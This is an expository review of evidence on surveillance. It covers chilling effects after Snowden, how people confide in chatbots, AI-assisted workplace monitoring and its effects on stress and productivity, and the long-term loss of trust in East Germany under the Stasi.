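Suppose a woman opposes a war and has just learned that her employer can read the staff chat. Schauer's theory predicts that she will still voice her opposition if she isn't worried about the law. Under the spiral of silence, she speaks only if she thinks most colleagues agree with her. Under Penney's theory, she might type something mildly supportive of the war without realising that she has adjusted her view. His theory also predicts that being watched could make her more abusive if she identified most with an online forum whose members enjoyed harassing people.

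This flexibility is a weakness, because the theory can explain both politeness and abuse unless researchers say in advance which group someone will follow. In a review of Penney's book, Chen (2026) illustrates the theory with passengers who line up at a bus stop although no rule requires it. If that is a chilling effect, then so are most good manners, and it is hard to see the harm. Still, Penney's theory, unlike Schauer's, predicts changed speech as well as missing speech, and the best-known studies measure only missing speech.

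### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

Researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. An earlier article, also called *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose them from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". After the leaks, average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

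An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (0 before the leaks, 1 after) + d × (months since the leaks)

Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly growth before the leaks, c is the sudden change when they came out, and d is the change in monthly growth afterwards. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had caused huge jumps in its readership. For the other 47 articles, b was 41,421, c was −693,617 and d was −67,513. Views therefore dropped at once by about a quarter, then fell by about 26,000 a month, after rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks.

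English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views at the same time, which leaves around 10 percentage points of the drop unexplained. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, hardly changed.

A comparison with 23 articles about security agencies and related subjects is less clear. In Penney's first analysis, views of these articles fell by about 19%, against 26% for the 30 terrorism articles that people found most sensitive. He writes that the 19% fall was not statistically significant, but the p-value in his results is 0.01, which researchers normally count as significant. After he corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the falls were 7% and 25%. The correction widened the gap between the two groups from 7 points to 18.

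The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 also complicates the comparison, because it probably led people to read about terrorism, which would have made views unusually high just before the leaks. Students stop writing essays in June, which could also lower views, and the data include only one earlier June for comparison. The counts also leave out Wikipedia's mobile version, so some of the later decline may come from readers switching to phones, although that should have affected the comparison articles too.

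If the effect is real, it lasted at least 14 months, until Penney's data ended. But it didn't stop people who badly wanted to know something. In July 2014, during the second of the two wars, the Hamas article had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month.

Penney argues that fear of prosecution can't fully explain the drop, since there was no sign of anyone being prosecuted for reading Wikipedia. He also had 415 people rate the topics from 1 to 5. The average was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a topic, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. He takes this as support for Solove's broader account. But both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so the typical rater didn't expect to avoid most of these topics. Avoidance ratings were highest for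 bombs, at about 3.4 to 3.5. People could also fear a visit from the police without expecting to be prosecuted.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already used Google Trends, which shows the relative popularity of searches, to study 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive each term was. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says American searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by around 5%. In ten of America's main trading partners, people searched less for those terms and for personal ones such as "eating disorder". Looking up an eating disorder isn't a crime, so fear of exposure explains the drop in personal searches better than fear of the law.

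The foreign result may be less secure than the American one. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat described the change as confined to the United States, so the result may have depended on the version of the analysis. It also called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Fading interest in the Boston bombing could account for part of the American fall. Other countries are an imperfect comparison because their newspapers covered Snowden too. Marthews and Tucker's data end in December 2013, so they cover only about six months after the leaks.

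Surveys give higher figures. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, including 17% who had changed how they used search engines. This could be consistent with Tucker's 5%, because total sensitive searches would fall by about 5% if 17% of people cut theirs by 30%. People also tend to exaggerate in surveys how much they do to protect their privacy.

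### Minority opinions about air strikes

Page views can't show which people stop voicing their opinions. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied this in an experiment with 255 people, *Under Surveillance* (Stoycheff, 2016). She reminded a randomly chosen group of them that the government monitors what people do online. All the participants saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq. They said how willing they would be to respond to it and what they thought most Americans believed.

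The reminder most clearly affected people who thought surveillance was justified. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, they were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. The pattern was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance and didn't appear among those who opposed it.

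So the people most comfortable with being watched were those whose speech depended most on the majority view. Fear of punishment doesn't explain this well, since Americans can legally support or oppose an air strike. The spiral of silence and Penney's conformity theory both fit the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Stoycheff couldn't randomly assign attitudes, so it could also be that people who approve of surveillance care more about fitting in to begin with. Dividing 255 people by reminder, attitude and perceived majority leaves few in each group. Participants only said what they would do about an invented post, soon after reading the reminder, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would still hold back the next day.

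### Interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Unlike some people in Uganda, most of Stoycheff's participants had little reason to expect the police at their door. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped Ugandan police get into the encrypted chats of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. The police then stopped rallies he had planned and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. Huawei denied the report.

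Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about how state surveillance affected them for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023). The interviews shared common themes, which is some evidence of a wider pattern beyond the individual stories. A companion study of Zimbabwe, *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), takes its title from one person's description of living with surveillance.

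Interviews can uncover losses that page-view counts miss, such as a meeting someone skipped or a friend she stopped phoning. They are worse at identifying the cause. An activist who has seen colleagues beaten might avoid meetings even if the state had no interception equipment, and she might fear an informer more than a phone tap. Interviews also don't measure how common a reaction is or compare the same people before and after surveillance began. Where surveillance and arrests continue, it makes little sense to ask how long the chilling effect lasts after the initial shock.

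Schauer's theory is also hard to apply to these countries, though fear of punishment is relevant. He was writing about people who worry that a court will misapply a vague law. A clearer law wouldn't reassure someone who expects the police to ignore it.

### Seeing faces sooner

Penney says people are "wired to be chilled", and that some of this chilling happens without their awareness. *Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) reports an Australian experiment that provides limited support for the second claim. Students sat alone in a booth and looked into a device that showed a different image to each eye. One eye saw a flickering coloured pattern, which at first kept them from noticing a photograph of a face shown to the other eye. They pressed a key as soon as they could tell which side the face was on.

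One group of students saw a live video feed of the booth and agreed to be monitored, then did the task in front of four cameras. They noticed the faces after 3.02 seconds on average, compared with 3.79 seconds for students without cameras. Most of the monitored students said they felt only mildly watched, and all thought the cameras hadn't affected their performance.

Seymour and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 42 new participants, using striped patches instead of faces. The two groups took almost the same time, 3.81 and 3.86 seconds, and the researchers concluded that being watched affects how people process faces specifically. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups is wide, from about −0.9 to 1.0 seconds, so the cameras could have sped up the detection of stripes as much as that of faces.

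The main experiment was also small, with 54 students, and parts of the paper are inconsistent. The sizes of the two groups are swapped between the abstract and the method section. The researchers say they excluded people who scored above 39 on a scale of general anxiety, but they report an average score of 47.9 for each group.

Even if the result holds up, noticing a face sooner is different from conforming or keeping quiet, and it may be harmless. The experiment lasted one session and used very conspicuous cameras, so it can't show whether the effect would last in someone who passes the same camera every morning.

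### Talking to a machine

A web search for "lump in neck" leaves three words on record. A woman who tells a chatbot about the lump may also explain why she hasn't told her husband, so she has more to hold back if she worries about being recorded.

People can be more open when they believe they are talking to a machine. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of opening up and worried less about making a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose things.

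The machine helped because people thought no person was listening. When a chatbot keeps logs, a person may read them later, so how much someone tells it may depend on whether she is thinking of the machine or the possible reader.

Many people confide in chatbots even after being told that their conversations are being recorded. The WildChat dataset came from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their conversations. In 2024 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that conversations in WildChat and a similar collection included names, drug habits and detailed sexual preferences. However, people who objected to the logging had presumably gone elsewhere, and those who agreed may soon have forgotten about it.

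In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By then a court order to preserve deleted chats had been in the news for months. OpenAI had also disclosed in August that human reviewers read some conversations about harming other people and could refer them to the police. Many people clearly still confided in the chatbot, but the estimate can't include anyone who typed a sentence, thought about who might read it and deleted it before sending it.

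OpenAI could study this much as Penney studied Wikipedia, by comparing how often people raised sensitive topics before and after the news of the court order. It could also compare the change in medical questions with the change in questions about, say, recipes. Outside researchers would need the company to share the counts.

It is easier to find out whether people agree to AI transcription than whether it changes what they say. In 2025 Katharine Lawrence and colleagues asked about a hundred patients about software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes. After a brief description, 82% said they would consent. When they learned more about the AI, the storage of their data and the companies involved, only 55% would. These figures don't show whether recording would change what patients tell their doctors, since a patient who agrees might still leave out how much she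 drinks.

An older case comes closer to showing how a transcript affects speech. Staff at the US Federal Reserve taped its interest-rate meetings to help them write the minutes. Most of the policymakers thought the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that the staff had kept transcripts going back to 1976, and the Fed soon agreed to publish transcripts after five years. The meetings were taped as before, but the policymakers now knew that the record would last and that outsiders would read it.

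In a 2018 paper, the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse these transcripts. They compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones. They found signs that publication made the newer members prepare more thoroughly but also conform more, and judged that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm of conformity.

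This is unusually good evidence that a lasting record changes what people say, and it supports Penney's point that the result isn't always silence. But these were senior officials speaking for the historical record, and their words were released only after five years. If an AI assistant sends the transcript of a staff meeting to the manager within minutes, a junior employee has less time to make up for a mistake before it is seen, and may have less to gain from showing that she prepared.

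### Who is missing from the averages

Sceptics can fairly point out that people didn't stop talking. The effect on Google searches was about 5%, researchers haven't tracked any of these effects over many years, and more than a billion people use chatbots. If surveillance silenced people on a large scale, the effect should be easier to see.

These studies can't detect a change confined to a small group of people. The margin of error on the sudden drop Penney found was about 10% of monthly views, so his analysis might have missed it if every tenth reader had stopped looking at the terrorism articles. A 5% fall in searches could mean that everyone searched slightly less, or that one person in twenty stopped completely. Those who stop are unlikely to be a random selection. Levy (2022), in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, accepts much of Penney's conformity theory but draws attention to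 the differences between the people it describes. A retired engineer and an asylum seeker may read the same article about a banned organisation, but only the asylum seeker risks deportation if an official misunderstands why.

People who depend on speaking or reading freely may also react more strongly. In a 2013 PEN America survey of writers, 28% of respondents said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. Writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to respond, so the figure isn't a reliable estimate for writers in general.

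In 2014 the sociologist Sarah Brayne used large American surveys to compare people who had been stopped by the police, arrested, convicted or jailed with people who hadn't. The first group was less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups, which mostly don't, so general withdrawal from society is a less likely explanation. A criminal record can itself keep someone from getting a job, and poverty can keep people away from doctors and banks, so Brayne's statistical controls may not have removed every other cause. Still, her comparison is a better guide than a national average to who is absent from record-keeping institutions.

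Researchers should not assume a chilling effect wherever they find silence. Solove has pointed out that if courts believed everyone who claimed to have been chilled, anyone could win such a case, but that if courts demand proof, they often require evidence nobody could produce. American courts have mostly demanded proof. In February 2013, less than four months before Snowden's first leaks appeared, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the National Security Agency's surveillance. It called the plaintiffs' fears "too speculative" and ruled against them partly because they couldn't show that the agency was likely to intercept their communications.

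## What monitoring does to people at work

Those plaintiffs couldn't show that anyone was listening to them, but employees usually know their employer is recording them. This has let researchers compare monitored and unmonitored workers since the 1980s, longer than for most other kinds of recording.

### What employers record and what AI adds

In 2020 a New York Times technology reporter gave his boss access to software that tracked his working day at home, including the websites he visited and his GPS position. By 10.09 am he was reading about the Irish village where Matt Damon was spending the pandemic. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) quotes his account and cites a survey of 239 large corporations, more than half of which tracked things such as employees' emails, biometric data or whom they met.

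Some software counts keystrokes or takes a screenshot every few minutes. Call centres record calls, and in warehouses handheld scanners also time the workers. France's data protection authority reported in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses there flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and scanners that stayed idle for ten minutes or more. In 2025 Microsoft announced a Teams feature that uses office Wi-Fi to show which building someone is working in, although employers have to switch it on.

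Most of this data used to go unread. A call-centre supervisor might listen to a few of each agent's calls a month, but AI can transcribe, summarise and score every call. In February 2026 Burger King said it was testing an AI assistant in restaurant workers' headsets that also listens for phrases such as "please" and "thank you". The company described it as a coaching tool.

Employers can also use the records to train AI to do the work. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to collect training data for AI agents. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. Meta said it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. Even if it keeps that promise, employees may worry that they are helping to train AI that will replace them.

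The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave about 1,600 of its customer-support agents an AI assistant trained on past support chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned partly from what the best agents typed, so their records mainly helped their colleagues and employer.

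### Small average effects

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples from 63 studies. It reports the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
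| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

A correlation of 0.11 means that if 100 monitored workers and 100 unmonitored ones were ranked together by stress, about 54 of the monitored workers would be in the more stressed half, compared with about 46 of the unmonitored ones. This difference is small, although people may live with it all day for years.

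The effect on stress also varies a lot between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that monitoring probably goes with much more stress in some settings and slightly less in others. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces and zero in laboratories. This difference makes sense, since students in one laboratory study spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box and had little to lose if they were slow. But most of the workplace studies weren't experiments, so some of the stress may come from other things, such as tougher quotas at companies that monitor their staff closely.

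The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it didn't. The feedback may have had nothing to do with this difference, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces.

A second meta-analysis, by Ravid, White and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. An early version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. The version published in 2022, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It also found that monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took. The two meta-analyses drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence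 than it would be if they were independent.

An earlier meta-analysis (2019) did find that monitored workers performed better, so the question isn't fully settled. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. They provide little evidence about software that reads everything an employee writes.

### Curtains in a phone factory

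An average effect of zero could mean that monitoring does nothing, or that it helps in some ways and hurts in others. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found one way it can hurt. He studied a factory in southern China that had 14,000 workers and was then the world's second largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see across the enormous floors, and hat colours showed each person's job.

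Bernstein would have stood out there, so he sent in three Chinese-born undergraduates as ordinary workers. Only three managers knew who they were. The students lived in the dormitories, worked on the lines and dictated their observations to a recorder during breaks.

The other workers soon taught the students "a ton of little tricks" for working faster, and told them to stop using the tricks whenever a manager came near. The official procedure for one task was to fit covers and barcode stickers to circuit boards one at a time, then take every board out of its rack again to scan it. Workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and put them on the covers in batches. One of the students estimated that this was at least four times faster. Lines also used more people than the rules allowed, and sent the extra ones to a rest area when important visitors came. One worker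 always wrote 240 on the whiteboard that showed hourly output, whatever the line had made.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster earned them almost nothing extra. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and the workers hid their methods because explaining them to managers took time and could lead to trouble. The open floor made hiding easier, since they could see a manager's hat from far away.

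Bernstein came back to run an experiment, planning to make the lines even more visible. He had a curtain put up to separate two lines, and a worker said they could be much more productive with curtains all the way around. He decided to test her idea instead.

Bernstein randomly chose two production lines, each with a day and a night shift, and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Their output rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour. Over the same period, output in the 28 comparison groups went from 219 to 218. Depending on the statistical model, the curtains raised output by about 7–12%. He took these figures from the factory's computers, not the whiteboards.

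Output rose more on the night shift, which thought the curtains were there for the day shift. This suggests that the gain did not come only from people working harder because they knew they were in a study. But two lines is a small sample, and something unusual about either could have affected the result. Bernstein also measured output per line rather than per worker, so some of the gain may have come from extra people the curtain helped to hide.

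Bernstein had sent in two new students for the experiment, one of whom worked behind a curtain. Their observations and interviews pointed to other reasons for the improvement. Workers swapped places to clear bottlenecks and learned each other's jobs. They copied down English error messages that none of them could read, and a supervisor had an engineer translate them, so they no longer had to wait for help each time one appeared. They tried 16 new ideas in the first week. They also wasted less time watching for managers.

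With the curtains up, computers still counted every unit, and engineers could see from their desks when a line stopped. Managers had a record of results but could no longer see how workers achieved them. This worked because the hidden methods were mostly good. If workers had been skipping safety checks, the curtains could also have raised output, at least until someone was injured.

Software that records every movement would take away the privacy the curtains provided. A company that uses the recordings only to train AI should welcome the shortcuts, since they show how people really do the job. But workers who expect to be disciplined for taking shortcuts, or replaced by a system that has learned them, have good reason to follow the slow official procedure while the software is running.

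### Why monitored people may break more rules

The phone workers broke rules to get more done, but other monitored employees broke them in ways that hurt their employer. The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees for an article reproduced in EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*. Monitored employees were more likely to say they took unapproved breaks, stole office supplies or worked slowly on purpose. This could be because employers install monitoring where staff already steal.

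Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who thought they were being monitored cheated more.

The researchers suggest that monitoring makes people feel less in charge of their own conduct. If a system is responsible for catching wrongdoing, people leave it to the system and pay less attention to their own moral standards. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

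A simpler explanation is that people take monitoring as an insult and retaliate. That would also fit the finding about fairness. Researchers could test between the two explanations by giving monitored people a chance to cheat someone other than their employer. If they stole from a charity box, for example, revenge on their boss wouldn't explain it, but feeling less responsible for their conduct might.

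Monitoring can still reduce a specific kind of theft. In 2015 Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect waiters stealing through the till. The thefts it could identify fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters put more effort into selling. The software flagged a few kinds of clearly dishonest transaction and monitored almost nothing else the waiters did.

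### A machine or a person watching

AI lets an employer monitor people without any person looking at the data. Two sets of experiments disagree about whether employees would prefer this.

Raveendhran and Fast told 117 students that an app would track them during a test, and 79% chose a version run only by an algorithm over one that involved a human analyst. In another experiment, 215 business students compared job offers from two companies that tracked social interactions with electronic badges. They preferred the company where only an algorithm analysed the data, mainly because they worried less about someone thinking badly of them.

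Participants weren't keen on either job, rating their likelihood of accepting at 3.5 and 2.7 out of 7. In a later experiment that included a company with no monitoring, 82% of people who imagined working there liked the arrangement, compared with 47% for tracking by an algorithm and about 41% for tracking by a person.

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had 157 students think up ideas for a theme park on a video call while either a research assistant or a supposed "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. Three minutes in, the monitor told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Of the students with the AI monitor, 31% later criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those with the human one. The students with the AI monitor also came up with fewer ideas when working alone afterwards, 6.1 on average compared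 with 8.4.

Politeness may explain part of the difference in criticism, since students might not want to complain about an assistant they had just met, but it doesn't easily explain why those with the AI monitor had fewer ideas. In a second version, which made the two conditions more alike, students with the AI monitor again had fewer ideas and felt less free to act as they wished. But feeling less free didn't statistically account for the drop in ideas, so the reason for it is unclear.

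Schlund and Zitek suggest that the effect of monitoring depends on its purpose. They had 814 people imagine selling by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. People felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under the person when the aim was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve.

In an experiment with 1,101 employed Americans, Raveendhran and Fast varied the purpose of monitoring and whether an algorithm or a person did it. Even when the company would use the data for decisions about staff, people slightly preferred the algorithm, rating it 2.9 out of 7 compared with 2.6 for a person.

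The experiments also differed in what people had to fear. A badge that records whom someone talks to could reveal something embarrassing, but an algorithm won't repeat it to colleagues. The theme-park students had nothing to be embarrassed about, but they were judged negatively by a system they may have thought couldn't understand what they were doing. One complained that the AI's message arrived while people "were just trying to think of ideas". Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked whether people would accept the tracking, while Schlund and Zitek concentrated on how free people felt and whether they resisted.

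So both findings could be right if people dislike a person seeing their private behaviour and also dislike a machine judging them without the context. An experiment could test this by separately varying who sees the data and who makes the decision. If the explanation is correct, employees would most prefer that an algorithm show them their full record privately and that a person who can hear their side decide about their pay. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), a survey of 435 European online workers, also points to lost context as a factor in whether people comply with algorithmic monitoring or resist it.

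Participants in these experiments also had a guarantee that no person would read their data, and real employees rarely get one. If a company stores the data, a manager or an opposing lawyer may read it years later, even if only software reads it today.

### Where monitoring helps

Monitoring works best when a number measures most of what the job requires. The sociologists Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson studied an Indian garment factory that began showing workers their individual output in real time. Workers doing simple tasks made a game of beating their own count and became more productive. Those doing complex tasks became less productive, because the count left out much of what made their work good.

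In a similar example from call centres, Bhave (2014) found in *The Invisible Eye?* that agents handled calls better when they were electronically assessed more often. The measure was call quality, which is close to what the employer wanted, whereas an agent judged only on keeping calls short could improve her score by hanging up on people.

Even well-chosen monitoring may work only while it lasts. Bradley Staats and colleagues followed hospital staff whose badges recorded whether they washed their hands. Handwashing increased a lot at first, but the gain later shrank. When hospitals switched the system off, staff washed their hands less than before it was installed. They may have come to rely on the badge to remind them.

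Using monitoring data for coaching seems better than using it for control. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. They contrasted this with supervisors who used it to help staff develop. In Schlund and Zitek's study, people imagining a sales job were also less inclined to quit when the analysis was meant to help them improve, whoever carried it out. But Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of monitoring for coaching to say whether it reduces stress.

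Giving workers some control over the monitoring may help too. In a 1996 experiment, Jeffrey Stanton and Janet Barnes-Farrell let some people delay or block the monitoring of their work. Those people felt more in control and did the task better than people who couldn't. An employer might let an employee pause the screen recorder while she tries a new method, much as the curtain let the phone workers experiment.

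An employee also has to believe that a coaching tool will be used only for coaching. If her employer stores staff scores for years, a new manager who needs to cut ten jobs will have a ready-made ranking, whatever the old manager promised. The promise is easier to believe if the tool shows her scores only to her and deletes them after a month.

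## What constant recording does to trust

It is hard to say whether recording increases trust, because people use the term both for believing a person and for relying on a record. An employee who takes her manager's word that her scores disappear after a month is trusting him. If she can open the system and see that last month's scores are gone, she can rely on the record and doesn't need to trust him on that point. She may also trust her manager but not the company, or the company but not her colleagues. A taxi app that logs every journey can make a passenger more willing to get into a stranger's car without improving her opinion of strangers or of the company that keeps the log.

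### Two views of checking

Records let people deal with strangers they would otherwise avoid. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer sell matched lots of old postcards, some under his own well-reviewed name and some under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his history. Someone who moves to a city where nobody can vouch for her may get a flat because she can show five years of paid rent.

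The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more checking produces more trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) starts from the point that every guarantee is incomplete. Auditors check accounts and examiners check students, but somebody has to trust the auditors and examiners. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", she says, so trust matters most where we can't check.

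She criticised the growth of targets, audits and compulsory record-keeping in British public services. She argued that doctors were losing time with patients because they had to document their work, partly to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. Officials chose measures that were easy to count, staff chased those measures, and the public then distrusted the staff for doing so. Openness could also make people less honest. A head teacher who knows that others will read the reference she is writing may make it bland rather than truthful.

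O'Neill also points out that families and friends trust each other without full disclosure. She thinks deception damages trust far more than secrecy does. She still wants people to be able to check claims by tracing them to their source, asking questions and getting answers. A vast searchable archive doesn't necessarily help with that.

Part of her evidence is weak by her own standards. She treats growing reports of mistrust as a sign that the new accountability was failing, but she also argues that such reports are unreliable because people who tell pollsters they distrust doctors still turn up for their operations.

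A 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan gives her more direct support. Pairs of people who had cooperated under a binding contract trusted each other less once it was removed than pairs whose contract had not been binding, apparently because they attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract. Constant recording could have the same effect. If a babysitter has only ever worked in front of a camera, the parents have learned little from her good behaviour about what she would do without one.

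### Paying for a show of distrust

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people respond when someone protects himself against them. One player, the agent, had 120 points, and the other, the principal, had none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received double. If the agent gave x points, the payoffs were:

agent = 120 − x

principal = 2x

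A purely selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a small minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents said what they would give with and without the minimum.

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 points on average when the principal left them free and about 17.5 when he imposed the minimum, so he received about 11 points less by imposing it. With a minimum of 20, he received more by imposing it, because it forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the others held back. Most of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

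Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the two versions with the lower minimums on 476 people. They also found that some people gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to make control a mistake. The resentment seems real, but its size depends on who is playing. The game also forces a minimum on people, while a camera only records them. An employee could see the camera as the same insult or as a chance to prove that she did the work.

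Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, found a similar reaction to a real policy, the phone apps governments introduced to trace Covid contacts. Among about 4,800 people surveyed in Germany during the first lockdown, 36% fully agreed to use the app if it was voluntary, but only 18% did if the government made it compulsory and checked. Complete opposition was 22% for the voluntary app and 41% for the compulsory one. Schmelz asked about attitudes, not whether people would obey, so a compulsory app might still have reached more phones.

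Respondents who distrusted the government objected more to compulsion, but so did those who thought most people could be trusted, perhaps because they found it unnecessary and insulting. Germany made its app voluntary, and *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* found that trust in its security was important in people's decisions to download it. Few people can inspect an app's code, so most have to trust those who vouch for it.

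### Stasi informers

The best evidence on what surveillance does to trust over decades comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019; journal version 2021) examined whether people from more heavily infiltrated places trusted others less after the regime fell.

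The researchers compared counties on either side of the district borders that the regime drew in 1952. Comparing counties across the whole country would be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already unusual. Districts had no power to make laws, so people on both sides of a border lived under the same rules. But each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory, and some relied on informers much more than others. Many of the new borders also cut through old provinces, separating people who shared a history.

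The researchers paired neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border and compared people who had lived in them in 1989, wherever they moved later. In simplified form, they estimated:

outcome = a + b × (informers per resident) + (whatever the two counties share) + (age, sex and county characteristics)

Here b is the effect of interest. A county office might still have recruited more informers for local reasons, so the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted variation. They also found that, within the pairs, voter turnout, unemployment and support for extreme parties in the 1920s and 1930s were unrelated to how many informers the Stasi later had.

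The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, which is about 14 more per 10,000 residents. The average county had 38 per 10,000.

| Outcome after reunification | Change |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Political engagement | −0.18 standard deviations |
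| Monthly income of people in work | −€84 |
| Share of time spent unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Years of education | −0.28 |

The effect on trust is modest. If trust follows a bell curve, someone who would have been at the 50th percentile ends up at about the 46th. But the survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The effects were smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

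These results depend heavily on the border method. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi put more informers where people were already more trusting and economically active, which would hide the damage. That is plausible, but the border method relies on a small difference. The gap in informers between neighbouring counties was 0.15 percentage points across district borders, compared with 0.12 within districts.

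Some of the harm may also have come from learning who the informers were. Since 1992 people have been able to read their own Stasi files, and some discovered that a friend or spouse had informed on them. The researchers argue that the damage came earlier, because interest in politics was already lower in heavily infiltrated counties just after reunification. This is good evidence about politics, but the survey didn't ask about trust in strangers until eleven years after the files opened.

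The researchers also estimate that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This estimate is much less certain than the figures in the table, because it assumes that the effect stays the same down to zero informers, and no county had zero.

Schmelz found that older East Germans objected less than older West Germans to compulsory tracing apps and most other Covid measures. Growing up under surveillance may have led people to expect less of each other and to resist control less. But other differences between the two countries could also explain her result.

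### Cameras and friends

East Germans confided in friends without knowing which of them was an informer, so they had some reason to suspect every friend. A street camera doesn't give people a reason to suspect their friends. Lichter and colleagues therefore expect their findings about trust between people to matter less for electronic surveillance, though they think such surveillance could still damage trust in institutions.

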